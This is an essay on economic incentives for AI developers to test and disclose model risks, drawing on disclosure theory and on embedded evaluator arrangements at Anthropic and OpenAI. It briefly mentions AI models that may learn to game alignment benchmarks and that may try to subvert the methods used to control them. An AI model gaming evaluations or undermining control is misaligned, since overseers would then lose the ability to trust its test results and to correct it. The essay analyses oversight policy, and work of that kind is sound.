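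In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why silence may not help a seller. Suppose five makers each know how often their own model fails, and the rates are 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. If none of them publishes, buyers assume the average, 5%. The makers at 1% and 3% gain by publishing their rates, so they do. The average of the remaining three is 7%, so the maker at 5% publishes too. That leaves an average of 8%, so the maker at 7% also publishes. Only the worst maker stays silent, and buyers infer that its rate is 9%.

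This "unravelling" happens only if publishing is free, buyers can check what a maker publishes, and they think about what it means when a maker publishes nothing. Buyers often don't think about that. In the experiment on eye protection, people who saw no label treated the evidence much as if it were strong.

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that every firm has a result to publish. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study the case where some firms have never tested. A firm with a bad result can then withhold it and be mistaken for a firm that never tested.

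Go back to the model that fails either 1% or 9% of the time, and suppose that 100 makers have one like it. Half of them test. The 25 that find 1% publish, and the 25 that find 9% stay silent, along with the 50 that never tested. The average failure rate among the silent makers is

(25 × 9% + 50 × 5%) / 75 = 6.3%

This is over the limit, so a regulator that scores silent makers at their average would block them all. If only 20 makers test, the average is 5.4% and silent makers pass. Either situation can sustain itself, because makers have a reason to test only if silent makers are blocked, and that happens when more than 40% of makers test.

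The 6.3% is an ordinary expected value, not a penalty. Missing results raise the score because some makers are probably hiding bad ones. But the higher score is unfair to the 50 makers that really don't know their failure rates, since their models fail 5% of the time on average. Polinsky and Shavell find the same unfairness in their model, where buyers overestimate the danger from firms that haven't tested.

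### Forcing firms to publish can make them test less

Polinsky and Shavell show that making every firm publish what it finds lowers the value of a test to the firm. The firm can no longer hide a bad result. And if it doesn't test, buyers no longer suspect it of hiding one, so it loses less by staying ignorant.

In their model, a test is still worth something to the firm because knowing its product's risk helps it set a better price. The maker in the example with the 6% limit doesn't have that benefit. Once makers have to publish, the regulator can infer from silence that nobody has tested, so it goes back to scoring untested models at 5%, and the maker refuses the free test again. A disclosure law could therefore lead AI developers to test less and have less to disclose, unless the decision rule also holds back untested models.

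Either regime can be better for society. Forced publication lets buyers see any bad results, while voluntary publication leads more firms to test, and some of them discover and announce that their products are safer than people assumed. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition that determines which regime is better.

If a government could control how much firms test, it could require publication without this side effect. Regulators do control some testing. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. A manufacturer can comply fully without knowing how its brakes work for a 250-pound rider.

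Making firms pay for the harm they cause is another way to encourage testing. Suppose each percentage point of failures does $2 million of damage and the maker has to pay for all of it. An untested model would earn $8 million and cost an average of $10 million in damages, so the maker wouldn't release it even if the regulator allowed it. A test would be worth up to $3 million to the maker, because it has a 50% chance of showing that the model would do only $2 million of damage, which leaves $6 million after damages. This works without adjusting a score. But no company can pay for a catastrophe that does more damage than the company is worth, and those are the harms that matter most in the AI risk reports.

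### What it costs to penalise ignorance

Worst-case scoring gives the maker a reason to test, but that reason may be too weak or too strong. Suppose the model is worth $4 million more to users than they pay for it. With the maker's $8 million, the total benefit is $12 million, minus $2 million for each percentage point of failures. The model is worth having if it fails less than 6% of the time, which is why the regulator chose that limit.

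Releasing the model untested is worth an average of $2 million to everyone together. Testing first is worth $5 million, because half the time it leads to the release of a good model worth $10 million. The test is therefore worth $3 million to society, but worst-case scoring makes the maker willing to pay $4 million:

| Cost of the test | What the maker does under worst-case scoring | What would be best for everyone |
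|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Tests | Test |
| $3.5 million | Tests | Release untested |
| $5 million | Drops the model | Release untested |

In the last row, half of the models that developers drop would have failed only 1% of the time. If nobody knows how to do the test, its cost is effectively unlimited, and the penalty blocks models without anyone learning anything.

The penalty also favours large companies. A small company that expects $4 million from the same model would pay at most $2 million for a test. If the test costs $3 million, the large company releases its model and the small one gives up, though both models are equally likely to be safe.

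Makers will also look for tests that are easy to pass. Suppose the regulator blocks any model that hasn't passed a test, but doesn't examine how good the test is:

| Chance that a bad model passes | Maker's expected profit, before the cost of the test | Average failure rate of released models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4 million | 1% |
| 50% | $6 million | 3.7% |
| 90% | $7.6 million | 4.8% |

Developers benefit most from the least informative tests, so a rule that rewards testing has to grade tests by how often they would catch a bad model, not by how many runs they include.

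That is hard to do for misalignment. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. A developer could sincerely run every available benchmark and still be using something close to the last row of the table.

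Tests can also come too late, since outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer rewarded for passing a release test has little reason to look at what its models do before that test.

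### Rewards for better measurement

Cheaper and more informative tests avoid much of this trade-off. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025. One priority is better methods of quantitative risk assessment, "to reduce uncertainty and the need for large safety margins".

A safety margin gives developers a reason to measure their models well if better measurement reduces the margin. Suppose a regulator limits failure rates to 6% and requires the estimated rate to be at least 3 points below that limit for a poorly measured model, but only 1 point below it for a well measured one. A developer that estimates its model's failure rate at 4% can release it only under the smaller margin, so it has a reason to pay for good measurements. The regulator doesn't adjust the 4% estimate,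 so other people can still use it.

Song and colleagues also suggest that rival developers could share some of this work, including methods for evaluating risk, much as Boeing and Airbus collaborate on aviation safety. Shared tests would help small companies most, because they would no longer have to pay to develop each test themselves.

But a developer can earn a smaller safety margin only if someone has said how large the margin is, and few AI companies have. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. They think thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

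All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They often reserved the right to decide later, even about pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". A safety team that asks for money to run another month of tests can't point to a rule that would make the results affect the company's decisions.

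Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promised on paper, not what they did, and a company may test far more than its framework requires. The frameworks have also changed since then. Anthropic, for example, has published a third version of its own. Still, the difficulty of the task alone doesn't explain the low scores, since a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%.

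The law may even give developers a reason to make vague promises, unless it also requires specific ones. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. A company that promises to hold back any model with fewer than 1,000 test runs can be fined for releasing one after 900, while a company that promises only "appropriate" testing is much harder to fine.

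How well a penalty works depends on why the knowledge is missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a list compiled at Oxford, sorts the field's unsolved problems into three groups: lack of scientific agreement, AI practices that conflict with established risk management, and agreed practices that people don't carry out properly. It doesn't propose solutions, but its categories suggest when to use a penalty. A penalty should get a developer to run a widely accepted test it has skipped. But if no one knows how to measure the danger, the same penalty punishes careful and careless developers equally, and funding shared research would do more good.

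Ziosi and colleagues also warn against assuming that an area with few listed problems is well developed. People may understand it too poorly to say what the problems are. If a rule penalised developers for each gap they admitted, the developer that had looked hardest would have the longest list and receive the largest penalty.

### Checking whether ignorance is honest

When a developer says it doesn't know how dangerous its model is, outsiders usually can't tell whether that is true. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify that a firm hasn't tested, because the auditor can't find out what the firm knows. If an auditor could, developers that hadn't tested would no longer be suspected of hiding a 9% risk.

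In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let in outsiders who might do part of this job. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and said the company wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

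One case shows why such access matters. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the early warning threshold in its policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

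Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that it was less confident than before, but the public couldn't see how close the estimate was to the threshold. A developer that has to act once its estimate reaches 2 has an incentive to describe 1.97 as not yet at the threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen staff members and studied internal data, and that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The public learned METR's conclusion and how much of the supporting evidence was missing, but couldn't check the reasoning.

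OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's internal alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) includes some of Apollo's terms.

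| Assessment | Size | What the developer controls | What the assessor may tell the public about its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Redaction of non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depend on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; confirmation of what staff say | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions |
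| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Approval of Transluce's staff, requests for more access, redactions, and any results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions |

The last column matters most for honest ignorance. If Transluce reports that it asked for a set of test logs and OpenAI refused, readers know that the logs exist and can draw the conclusion that Grossman and Milgrom described. But Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, whether they behave well or badly, so readers will learn nothing from its silence about them. The unredacted findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

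METR and Transluce took no payment for these assessments, apart from computing and working space. Even so, critics doubt that embedded assessors can be independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month before Anthropic announced its terms, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The last point is right, but withdrawing access would be public, and people would probably read it as bad news. That offers some protection, though much weaker than a government's power to demand documents and make people testify under oath. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

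Assessors could also discourage testing in the way Polinsky and Shavell describe. A developer that knows METR will see every bad result may run fewer tests. Assessors can reduce this problem by running tests themselves. Transluce may use some of its own tools on the models it can reach, and METR will set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, so the developer no longer decides alone what to find out.

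Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely affect decisions. An assessor could truthfully certify that nobody knows whether a model fails 1% or 9% of the time. If the regulator still allowed the release of every model with an average estimated failure rate below 6%, the certificate would give the developer no more reason to find out.
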